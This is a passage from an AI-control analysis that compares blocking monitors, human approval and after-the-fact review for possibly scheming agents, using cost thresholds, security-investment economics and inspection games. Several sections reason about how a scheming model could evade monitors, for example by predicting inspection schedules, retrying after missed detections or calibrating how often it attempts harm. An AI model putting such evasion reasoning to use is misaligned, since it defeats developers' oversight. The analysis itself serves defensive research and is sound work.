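*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units, which is 57% less than running the second stage on everything.

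The first stage accounted for about 77% of the system's compute. Under the formula, halving the share of traffic passed on would reduce the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the first stage's compute would reduce it to 0.27. In the next version, the researchers replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that reads computations the model has already done. The probe uses almost no additional compute and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the formula gives an average of about 0.055. This is about one-eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

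Their paper gives the final version's computing overhead as 3.5%, relative to the original classifiers rather than the model. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, so the final version adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

Wrongful refusals also seem to have fallen, though two-stage screening probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The original classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. But when the researchers measured a system of the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

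The savings are smaller in a deployment where many ordinary actions look suspicious. An agent in Deployment B spends much of its time changing live systems, so a cheap filter might send half of its actions to the second stage. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the average cost would be 0.83 units. If the filter sent on more than two thirds of the actions, running the second stage alone on everything would be cheaper.

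A cheap first screen affects recall as well as cost. The two stages of auto mode performed as follows:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly flagged or blocked | Overeager actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check overturns about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter caught. If every action in the 200-action task went to the classifier, the filter alone would wrongly stop 17 of them, while the full system would wrongly stop fewer than one. For a coding assistant, most people would accept missing more overeager actions to avoid those interruptions. In a more dangerous deployment, a developer might prefer to have a person review everything the filter flags.

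The slower check cannot catch anything the filter misses, because it never receives those actions. The same limit applies to the lightweight screen that NDTV Profit describes in OpenAI's four-layer review system, except that OpenAI also passes on a random sample of unflagged activity.

### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is expensive. If a person spends 15 seconds on each of 200 actions, that adds 50 minutes to the task and costs $83 at $100 an hour. That might be worth paying in a dangerous deployment if people were good at spotting dangerous commands, but a study by Anthropic suggests they often aren't.

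Anthropic had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks and approve or reject the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

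Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let the tool run longer. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and an engineer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful. Still, the gap is so large that relying on a person clicking through routine requests would be unwise.

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode wouldn't have helped much in this study. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

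Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose which mode to use, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

People may review better when they have fewer, more meaningful decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, so this doesn't prove that people pay closer attention to them, but it does suggest that human approval is more useful for a proposed database migration than for each command within it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems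 themselves.

### What blocking misses

A blocking monitor has to judge an action quickly, often with little context. Auto mode's classifier does not read the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving an action. Without the earlier results, though, when an agent tries to cancel a computing job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

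Giving the monitor more context doesn't always help. When Anthropic included the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager behaviour. But more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public, seems to have helped. After changes of this kind, the monitor's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

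In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Developers can reduce these errors by stating clearly what each agent may do, but they can't foresee every case.

Harm that builds up over many steps, the main danger in Deployment C, is harder to block. OpenAI found that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Auto mode's rules would let the agent in Deployment C edit data and labels inside its project without a check, because someone can review the edits later. But the agent could corrupt a safety test with those edits.

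A monitor that reads whole sequences is more likely to detect such harm, but if it rereads the full record at each of 200 actions, it reads 20,100 actions in total, compared with 200 if it reads each action once. Reusing earlier computations means the rereading takes less computation. Rereading the full record only after every 20 actions would reduce the total to 1,100, but then as many as 20 actions could run before the monitor reads any of them, and in Deployment B one might be enough to cause a serious loss.

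How much blocking helps also depends on the monitor's recall. In the earlier example, an unmonitored attempt in Deployment B has an expected loss of about $7.1 million. If a monitor stops 83% of attempts, whatever their severity, the expected loss per attempt falls to $1.2 million. If it stops only 30%, the expected loss is still $5 million, with the same delays and compute use.

Auto mode's 83% recall was measured on only 52 real overeager actions, so its true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The miss rate could be even higher for a scheming model.

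Repeated attempts make review after the fact more likely to catch a model, but they can make blocking less effective. Suppose the monitor has a 17% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others. If the model can try three times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43%, compared with 17% if the first flag ends the task. Ending the task is therefore safer than letting the model try again, although a false alarm then stops the whole task instead of a single action. The difference is smaller if the monitor reliably recognises that kind of action, because it would block further attempts too.

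In April 2026, Anthropic was using either isolation or blocking classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents. It had not tested either measure against the pathways to catastrophe that worried it most, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two measures. It expected them to reduce a harmful attempt's chance of success only slightly. But it thought they would make it harder for a model to pursue those pathways unnoticed by the monitors that review its records afterwards.

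## A cost rule that joins probability, harm and price

A developer can compare no monitoring, review after the fact and blocking by adding what each one costs to the loss it would fail to prevent. The best regime has the lowest total:

total cost = cost of the regime + attempt probability × stakes × (1 − averted share)

The cost should include computing power, staff time, delay and legitimate work that the monitor blocks by mistake. The averted share is the fraction of the expected loss that the regime prevents. For review, it is roughly coverage × recall × the fraction of the loss that a response can still prevent. If a monitor examines everything, 72% of the harmful activity reaches someone who can respond, and the response prevents five sixths of the loss, the averted share is 60%. That share falls to about 10% if most of the damage is permanent by then and the response prevents only a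 seventh of the loss. A blocking monitor acts before the damage, so its averted share depends much less on whether the damage can be repaired.

The attempt probability has to cover the same period as the cost, which is one year in this section. The rule also treats a year's loss as the result of one attempt, so if a schemer would probably make several, the stakes should include the losses from the later ones.

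### The switching threshold

Suppose a developer has one regime and is considering a stronger one. The stronger regime is worth having if the extra loss it prevents is larger than its extra cost:

attempt probability × stakes × extra averted share > extra cost

Dividing both sides by the extra averted share gives the switching threshold as an expected loss:

switching threshold = extra cost ÷ extra averted share

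Dividing that by the stakes gives the threshold as an attempt probability.

Suppose review costs $0.5 million a year and averts 60% of reversible harm or 10% of irreversible harm, while blocking costs $4 million a year and averts 85% of either. If the harm is reversible, review is worth having once the expected loss exceeds about $0.83 million a year (0.5 ÷ 0.6). Blocking costs $3.5 million more than review and averts another 25% of the loss, so it is worth the extra cost once the expected loss exceeds $14 million a year (3.5 ÷ 0.25).

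The developer should compare each regime with the best of the cheaper ones, rather than only with no monitoring. Compared with no monitoring, blocking seems worthwhile once the expected loss passes 4 ÷ 0.85, or $4.7 million. But if the expected loss is $8 million and the harm is reversible, the total is $5.2 million with blocking and only $3.7 million with review.

### The same rule in medicine

Doctors have long had a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Pauker and Kassirer published it in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) to cover the choice of whether to run a test first. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter explaining the method to physicians, gives the original threshold as:

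treatment threshold = harm of treating a healthy patient ÷ (harm of treating a healthy patient + benefit of treating a sick one)

Doctors should treat if the probability of disease is above this threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy, which is very toxic. According to the chapter on diagnostic tests, many physicians would give blood thinners to some patients with only a 5% to 10% chance of a clot in the lung. A 5% threshold implies that they think the benefit to a sick patient is 19 times the harm to a healthy one.

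In the monitoring decision, the stronger regime corresponds to the treatment and an attempt corresponds to the disease. If a developer switches from review to blocking and no attempt comes, it has wasted $3.5 million. If an attempt comes and the stakes are $2 billion, blocking prevents $500 million more harm than review, for a net benefit of $496.5 million. The medical formula then gives 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 496.5), or 0.7%, the same as the switching threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the medical threshold in almost the same form as the monitoring one, dividing the harm of treatment by the product of the harm of the disease and the fraction of that harm the treatment prevents.

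They also warn against counting an outcome twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot that treatment is meant to prevent, so the clot can be counted in both the probability of disease and the harm. A developer could make a similar mistake with the earlier table of losses for the production agent (Deployment B), in which 60% of attempts fail or do little damage. If the developer multiplied the stakes from that table by the probability of a *successful* attempt, it would count the failures twice and underestimate the expected loss by 60%.

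The medical rule has better evidence behind it. Doctors can estimate from trials how well a treatment works, but nobody has run a trial of monitors on real schemers. The chapter also justifies the rule as a way to get the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions about many patients. A developer that runs one model everywhere can't count on its mistakes averaging out in the same way.

### Applying the rule to the three deployments

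Suppose that a large company runs all three of the deployments described earlier. The stakes here are illustrative and much higher than in the earlier examples:

- The sealed coding assistant (Deployment A) has stakes of $20 million. The harm is reversible because staff can discard or correct the code.
- The production agent (Deployment B) has stakes of $2 billion. In this version it can't reach private data, and the backups are good, so the harm is reversible too.
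- The research agent (Deployment C) has stakes of $100 billion. An unmonitored attempt is almost certain to succeed, nobody finds the problem until the next model is in wide use, and the likelihood of a $10 trillion catastrophe rises by one percentage point. The harm is irreversible.

With the costs and averted shares above, the thresholds are:

| Deployment | Review is best above | Blocking is best above |
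| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.2% | 70% |
| B | 0.042% | 0.7% |
| C | Never | 0.0047% |

The stakes in B are a hundred times those in A, so its thresholds are a hundredth of A's. Review is never the best choice in C because it averts so little of the harm. It would justify its cost only at an expected loss of $5 million or more, but blocking is already worthwhile at $4.7 million.

To use these thresholds, the developer needs an attempt probability for each deployment. The earlier example assumed 2% credence that the model is scheming, and that a schemer would act in a given month with a probability of 1% in A, 10% in B and 30% in C. If each month is independent, the chance that a schemer acts at least once in a year is 11% in A, 72% in B and 99% in C. Multiplying by the 2% credence gives these results:

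| Deployment | Attempt probability over a year | Total with no monitoring | Total with review | Total with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.23% | $0.05M | $0.52M | $4.0M |
| B | 1.4% | $28.7M | $12.0M | $8.3M |
| C | 2.0% | $1,972M | $1,776M | $300M |

So the company should block in B and C, and neither regime is worth its price in A. Scheming alone can't justify review in A, because the probability of an attempt would have to reach 4.2%, and it can't exceed the 2% credence that the model is a schemer. Review might still be worthwhile there because of reckless behaviour, which the developer should add to the expected loss. A cheaper check could also be worthwhile, since averting 60% of the loss from scheming in A is worth about $27,000 a year.

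In C, review is a poor substitute for blocking but probably a good supplement to it. Blocking still leaves an expected loss of $296 million. If review could avert 10% of that, adding it would save almost $30 million and cost $0.5 million. This assumes that review is as good at catching what the blocking monitor missed as it is at catching anything else. That may be optimistic, but review would be worth adding even if it were far worse at catching what the monitor missed.

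### Reversibility and small differences in credence

Suppose one employee thinks the attempt probability in Deployment B is 0.3% and another thinks it is 0.5%. Both figures are between 0.042% and 0.7%, so both employees should choose review, and they don't need to argue about the model's audits first.

Then an engineer discovers that the agent could delete the backups, which makes most of the harm irreversible. If the stakes are still $2 billion, review now averts only 10% of the loss, and the threshold for blocking falls from 0.7% to 0.24%. Both employees should now choose blocking. At a probability of 0.4%, halfway between their estimates, the totals are:

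| Harm in Deployment B | Review | Blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | $3.7M | $5.2M |
| Irreversible | $7.7M | $5.2M |

Whether the agent could delete the backups mattered more than the difference between the two estimates. It was also easier to settle, because the engineer could check the agent's permissions, while nobody can directly check whether the model is a schemer.

This holds only for fairly small differences in credence. Making the harm irreversible lowered the threshold for blocking by a factor of three, so a tenfold disagreement about the probability could easily matter more. Stakes can matter more than either, since they differ by a factor of 5,000 between Deployments A and C.

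### When a better estimate is worth buying

A better estimate of the attempt probability helps in choosing a regime only if it could change the choice. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the same rule for medicine, where doctors should order a test only if the result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. For example, a patient with typical chest pain has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76%, so they would treat this patient whatever the result.

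Suppose the plausible range for the attempt probability is 0.1% to 5% in each deployment. In Deployment C, even the bottom of the range is about twenty times the threshold for blocking, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. In A, the threshold for review is only just inside the range. If the probability were 5%, a developer with no monitoring would lose $100,000 a year more than one that used review, so it shouldn't pay much for a better estimate. In B, the threshold for blocking is well inside the range and a mistake could cost millions. Research into the probability is therefore most valuable for B, even though C is far more dangerous.

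The developer should also ask whether the evidence it could buy is strong enough to change its decision. At 2% credence that the model is a schemer, it would choose blocking in B. Suppose it could buy an audit that all honest models and half of schemers pass. If the model passes, credence falls to 1.0% and the attempt probability to 0.72%. That probability is still just above the 0.7% threshold, so the developer would keep blocking.

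If only a quarter of schemers would pass the audit, a pass lowers the attempt probability to 0.36%, and the developer can switch to review. That saves about $1.7 million a year, so the audit could be worth buying for the savings alone. But either audit might also catch a schemer. The developer would then probably withdraw the model from every deployment, which could be worth far more than the savings.

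### Choosing when the range is wide

Without better evidence, the developer still has to choose a regime for Deployment B, and it can start by looking at how badly each choice could turn out. Regret is the difference between the total cost of its choice and the total cost of the best choice for the true probability. (*Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, which adds regret to Pauker and Kassirer's model, treats it as a feeling that patients have when they compare their outcome with the one they gave up. For a company, it can simply be an amount of money.)

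| Choice in Deployment B | Total if the probability is 0.1% | Total if it is 5% | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring | $2.0M | $100.0M | $81.0M |
| Review | $1.3M | $40.5M | $21.5M |
| Blocking | $4.3M | $19.0M | $3.0M |

If the developer chooses review and the probability is really 5%, its total is $40.5 million when it could have been $19 million, so its regret is $21.5 million. If it chooses blocking and the probability is really 0.1%, its regret is $3 million. A developer that wants to minimize its worst regret should choose blocking.

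The developer could instead base the decision on the mean probability, as minimising expected cost requires. If every value in the range is equally likely, the mean is 2.55%. The total is then $20.9 million with review and $11.7 million with blocking, so this method also leads to blocking.

They had to agree because, in a choice between two regimes, the regret from picking the wrong one grows steadily as the true probability moves away from the switching threshold in either direction. The regime with the smaller worst regret is therefore always the one that is best at the midpoint of the range. Minimising the worst regret gives the same answer as treating the two ends of the range as equally likely, even though it appears to avoid assigning probabilities.

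The methods can disagree if the developer has reason to think the low end is more likely. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* represents a doctor's uncertainty by giving the probability of disease two possible values. Similarly, suppose the attempt probability in B has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 5%. The mean is 0.59%, and review is better by about $0.55 million a year. Blocking becomes better on average once the chance of the higher figure passes about 12%.

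Using the mean seems better if the developer can defend its weights, since it would be odd to ignore evidence that one end of the range is much more likely. If it can't, the regret calculation at least shows that blocking risks wasting $3 million, while review risks losing seven times as much. But that result depends on which values people consider plausible. If they lowered the top of the range from 5% to 1.2%, the midpoint would fall below the threshold and the method would favor review.

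The regret table also limits what the developer should pay for a better estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the probability is 5%, the developer would choose review and have an average regret of $2.15 million. Even a perfect estimate could save at most that much per year in Deployment B, although the same research might help with other deployments.

### How much to spend when the amount can vary

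So far the developer has chosen between regimes with fixed prices. But it could often spend a bit more or less, for example by sampling more traffic or hiring another reviewer. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) studies how much a company should spend on protecting information when it can choose any amount.

In their model, v is the probability that an attack would succeed without new spending, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability of an attack. The expected loss without new spending is therefore vL. If the company spends z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), and its net benefit is:

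net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the vulnerability by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the company likes. They also assume that there is a single threat, that spending does not affect its likelihood, and that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average results.

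They then show that, for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the simplest case, S is v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. With x = αvL, the best share of the expected loss to spend is (√x − 1)/x, which peaks at 25% when x is 4. The general form of the first family raises the denominator to a power β of at least 1. The highest share is then (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 30% when β is 2 and approaches 1/e as β grows. The second family has the same ceiling.

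Spending need not rise steadily with vulnerability. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which explains the model to managers, has an example in which a company protects several databases and decides on its spending a million dollars at a time. It assumes that spending reduces vulnerability faster where vulnerability is highest. For two databases that would each cost $100 million to lose, the savings are:

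| Chance of a breach | Saved by 1st million | 2nd million | 3rd million | 4th million | Amount to spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $10.0M | $3.3M | $1.7M | $1.0M | $4M |
| 80% | $70.0M | $7.0M | $1.7M | $0.6M | $3M |

The more vulnerable database has four times the expected loss but gets the smaller budget, because its first million removes most of the danger. (The fourth million for the other database only breaks even.)

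The best amount to spend can also fall at high vulnerability because protection barely works there. This happens in Gordon and Loeb's second family, where S is v raised to the power αz + 1. In their example, with L at $400,000, the company should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Spending $50,000 would avert about $59,000 of expected loss at a vulnerability of 50%, but only $18,000 at 90%. Gordon and Loeb compare this to a planned sale of part of a business, which could leak through so many people that monitoring them all would cost too much and achieve too little.

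Monitoring for deliberate underperformance in Deployment C may pose a similar problem, because more monitoring might do little to reduce the expected loss, even if that loss is high.

There isn't much evidence that real security spending follows the second family. The supporting evidence Willemson discusses in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* is a study of email viruses that compared this family only with Gordon and Loeb's other one. He points out that under the second family's formula, spending doesn't help if an attack is certain to succeed. He also finds that Gordon and Loeb's assumptions allow a more vulnerable system to end up safer than a less vulnerable one after the same spending, and he proposes an extra condition to rule this out.

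### Why 37% is not a general limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied to every case that meets their assumptions. Willemson's earlier paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), shows that it does not. In his counterexample, a company can secure a system completely by spending an amount b. Spending a smaller amount z reduces the vulnerability from v to v(1 − z/b)^k. When k is close to 2 and b is about equal to the expected loss, the best amount to spend is close to half the expected loss. If the expected loss were $10 million, the company would spend about $5 million and still expect to lose about $2.5 million.

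He adjusts the formula to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions without changing this result. If he drops a technical condition about smoothness, the best amount to spend can approach 100% of the expected loss. He says earlier counterexamples departed further from the original model, some by dropping the assumption of diminishing returns. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% result to a large class of formulas. So the 37% ceiling holds for many plausible cases, but a developer would need to know how its own spending reduces harm before relying on the ceiling.

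Gordon and Loeb's result assumes no new fixed costs, which is the more important problem for monitoring. In the running examples, a developer spends either $4 million on blocking or nothing. In Deployment C, blocking becomes worthwhile when the expected loss reaches $4.7 million, and it then costs 85% of that loss. A developer that followed the 37% ceiling would wait until the expected loss reached $10.9 million, so it would go without blocking in some cases where it was worth having.

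Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because a company facing one would not be risk-neutral. That puts Deployment C outside their model. They note that the more a company dislikes risk, the more it should spend, so it is doubtful that a rule based only on expected cost would lead to enough protection for Deployment C.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts, as a schemer's attempts might. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing a rational attacker may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss, which could matter if an AI responds to being monitored. Gordon and colleagues have also extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include harm to outsiders.

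### If the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows what numbers to put into it. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to determine the probabilities in their model. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that even in medicine the threshold model has not been widely used, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from the ones doctors act on.

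But choosing the best regime doesn't always require accurate inputs. The table below shows how far each input would have to move from its value in the running examples, with the others fixed, before a different regime became best.

| Input | A: no monitoring, unless | B: blocking, unless | C: blocking, unless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt probability | It rises from 0.23% to 4.2% | It falls from 1.4% to 0.7% | It falls from 2.0% to 0.0047% |
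| Stakes | They rise from $20M to $367M | They fall from $2B to $975M | They fall from $100B to $239M |
| Cost of review | It falls from $0.5M to $27,000 | No change is enough | No change is enough |
| Cost of blocking | It falls from $4M to $39,000 | It rises from $4M to $7.7M | It rises from $4M to $1.5B |
| Averted share of review | No change is enough | It rises from 60% to 73% | It rises from 10% to 85% |
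| Averted share of blocking | No change is enough | It falls from 85% to 72% | It falls from 85% to 10% |

The case for blocking in B depends heavily on the estimates. Review would be better if either the probability or the stakes were slightly less than half the estimated value, or if the blocking monitor averted a moderately smaller share of the loss. It could well avert less, because the best published recall figures come from tests on overeager agents, and recall could be lower for a schemer. The case for some monitoring in B is much stronger, because review beats no monitoring unless the estimate of expected loss is about 34 times too high.

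In C, blocking would still be best even if the estimates of the probability and the stakes were both ten times too high. People who disagree strongly about how likely scheming is could therefore agree to block in C.

However, the estimate of the stakes in C could easily be wrong by more than that. The $100 billion figure assumes an unmonitored attempt would almost certainly succeed. In the earlier example, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, and the stakes were $50 million. At those stakes, the expected loss is about $1 million a year, and neither review nor blocking is worth its price.

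The result in B also depends heavily on the stakes. If they were $7.1 million, as in the earlier table, the expected loss would be about $100,000 a year. That is too little to justify either regime at these prices, though monitoring would presumably cost less in a smaller operation.

A developer that is unsure about C should therefore concentrate on what an attempt could achieve there. It could ask its own staff to try to corrupt a training run or a safety test, and count how often the existing checks catch them. If 5% of their attempts succeeded, and a success was worth $50 billion, as in the earlier example, the stakes would be $2.5 billion, about ten times what blocking requires. If one in a thousand succeeded, the developer could reasonably choose a cheaper regime, provided it believed its staff had tried as hard and as skilfully as the model would.

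## When the model may respond to being monitored

The cost rule used a fixed attempt probability, so the model would try to do harm equally often whether the developer chose blocking, review or no monitoring. Anthropic's argument about repeated attacks also used a fixed attack rate. That is reasonable for a reckless model, which doesn't consider whether anyone is watching. But a schemer that weighs its chances may attempt harm less often when it expects to be caught. The developer's choice of monitoring would then change the attempt probability used to make that choice.

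Tax authorities face the same difficulty, since people's honesty depends partly on how likely they are to be audited. *The Tax Compliance Game* criticises economic models that look only at the individual taxpayer's decision and treats non-compliance as an interactive system.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule, and each has to guess what the other will do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later use in auditing and environmental surveillance. In an early version, from *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

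A simple version for AI monitoring covers a single task. The developer decides whether to inspect it, and a schemer decides whether to attempt harm, without either seeing the other's choice. The game needs these quantities:

- Inspecting the task costs the developer c.
- An attempt causes harm H unless an inspection catches it, which happens with probability r, the monitor's recall.
- The schemer gains G if the developer misses the attempt and loses L if the developer catches it. The units don't matter, only the ratio of G to L.
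- The developer's credence that the model is scheming is p, and an honest model never attempts harm.

Reinganum and Wilde's *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* similarly assumes that a fixed fraction of taxpayers comply voluntarily and the rest act strategically.

If a schemer attempts harm in a fraction a of tasks, an inspection prevents an average loss of p × a × r × H. This average is highest, at p × r × H, when a schemer attempts harm in every task. If that maximum is less than c, the developer shouldn't inspect at all, and a schemer will then attempt harm in every task because it faces no risk.

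If p × r × H is more than c, neither the developer nor a schemer can settle on always or never acting. A schemer would always make an attempt if the developer never inspected, which would make inspections worthwhile. It would stop if the developer always inspected and recall were high enough, but then the inspections would be wasted. In the stable outcome, the developer inspects at random and the schemer makes attempts at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

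A schemer has nothing to gain by changing if its expected gain from an attempt equals its expected loss. If the developer inspects a fraction q of tasks, this requires:

(1 − q × r) × G = q × r × L

Solving for q gives the inspection rate:

inspection rate = G ÷ (r × (G + L))

The developer has nothing to gain by changing if an inspection prevents exactly what it costs, so p × a × r × H = c. Solving for a gives the schemer's rate:

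schemer's attempt rate = c ÷ (p × r × H)

Suppose p is 2%, r is 0.8, c is $1, H is $1,000, G is 1 and L is 4. The developer inspects 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5), or 25%, of tasks. A schemer attempts harm in 1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000), or 6.25%, of its tasks. Its chance of being caught per attempt is 25% × 80%, or 20%, so its expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals its expected loss (0.2 × 4).

The inspection rate doesn't depend on p. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows the same pattern in a general game with two choices on each side, where each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. A higher credence makes the developer readier to inspect, so a schemer has to attempt less often to leave the developer indifferent:

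| Credence in scheming | Tasks inspected | Schemer's attempt rate | Developer's average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100% | $1.00 |
| 0.2% | 25% | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| 2% | 25% | 6.25% | $1.25 |
| 10% | 25% | 1.25% | $1.25 |

The last column includes the harm that inspections fail to prevent. The best monitoring rate jumps from zero to 25% when credence passes 0.125%, and stays at 25% for any higher credence. An employee who puts the credence at 0.1% should therefore not inspect at all, while employees who put it at 0.2% and 10% should both inspect at the 25% rate.

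The attempt rates assume a schemer that knows what its developer believes and can act at random at exactly the right rate, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Mythos Preview, at least, was poor at controlling how often it acted.

### Announcing the rate in advance

The developer does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate and tell the model. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, studied an inspector who can announce its random strategy beforehand. The inspected party has already promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to break that promise. A schemer is in much the same position because it has to appear cooperative.

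In the running example, if the developer commits to inspecting slightly more than 25% of tasks, a schemer expects to lose by attempting harm and stops. The table compares this with the uncommitted game, and with a schemer that attempts harm in every task whatever the developer does:

| At 2% credence | Tasks inspected | Cost of inspections | Remaining expected loss | Total per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
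| Schemer ignores monitoring | 100% | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Schemer weighs its chances, no commitment | 25% | $0.25 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Schemer weighs its chances, commitment | Just over 25% | $0.25 | $0 | $0.25 |

Commitment also makes inspection worthwhile at a fifth of the credence otherwise required. Without any inspections, the expected loss per task is p × $1,000, which exceeds $0.25 once p passes 0.025%.

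Commitment could also make late review more valuable. If a review comes too late to prevent any harm, an uncommitted developer in this game has no reason to do it. A committed developer might still deter the attempt, as long as getting caught late is as bad for the schemer as getting caught early. Late detection may not be as bad if the schemer has already achieved its goal.

The promise to inspect is hard to keep because, if deterrence works, every inspection finds nothing and somebody will propose cutting inspections to save money. Von Stengel notes that an inspector who cannot commit to inspecting would stop once the other side obeyed. His inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. A developer could pay for reviews in advance, let software choose which tasks to review, and have an outside auditor check that the reviews happen.

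Developers already announce some of their monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored all its internal work with GPT-6 Astra. This in effect announced 100% coverage, but a schemer would also care about recall.

Committing to the bare minimum would be unwise because nobody knows G or L. If G is really 2, the necessary rate is 42%. If a developer had committed to 26%, a schemer would make an attempt in every task, and the developer's average cost would be about $16. Committing to 50% costs $0.50 and deters any schemer whose gain is at most two thirds of its possible loss.

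### Why the sample should be random

A developer could also reach 25% by inspecting every fourth task. But if the model could predict the schedule, it would face no chance of detection on the other three, and the announced rate would not deter it. With a random draw, every task carries the same risk of inspection, even if the model knows the rate.

A fixed quota can cause a similar problem. In von Stengel's version of the game, the other side can count how many of the inspector's set number of inspections have been used. When the inspector commits to its random schedule, the other side obeys until the inspections run out, then breaks the rule whenever it can profit. A developer whose staff read a set number of cases each week could avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each task, whether to review it, so the chance of inspection never falls to zero. Von Stengel suggests a related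 extension in which a treaty sets an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

Inspections can be random and still be more frequent for some tasks than for others. Von Stengel lets some violations be worth more than others, as when someone steals nuclear material in stages and the theft that completes a bomb is worth the most. One inspection schedule still works for all of them, but only because he makes the penalty proportional to the reward. A model that gets caught would probably lose about the same amount, through retraining or withdrawal, whether the gain was large or small. If that loss, L, stays at 4, a task with a gain of 8 needs an 83% inspection rate. The research agent (Deployment C) should therefore be inspected more often when it works on a decisive safety test than when it tidies up file names.

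The developer must also decide how thoroughly to inspect each task. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies an inspectorate that must allocate its effort between two parties and can miss violations. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspectorate should concentrate on one party chosen at random. If each extra unit adds less, it should divide its effort evenly.

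Suppose a reviewer has four hours for four long transcripts. If the reviewer would catch a problem 10% of the time after reading a transcript for one hour and 80% of the time after four, then spending all four hours on one random transcript gives each problem a 20% chance of being found, compared with 10% for spending an hour on each. If one hour is enough to catch half the problems, the reviewer should spend an hour on each. Subtle sabotage of research seems more like the first case, because a quick reading may reveal almost nothing.

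### Does a model mind getting caught?

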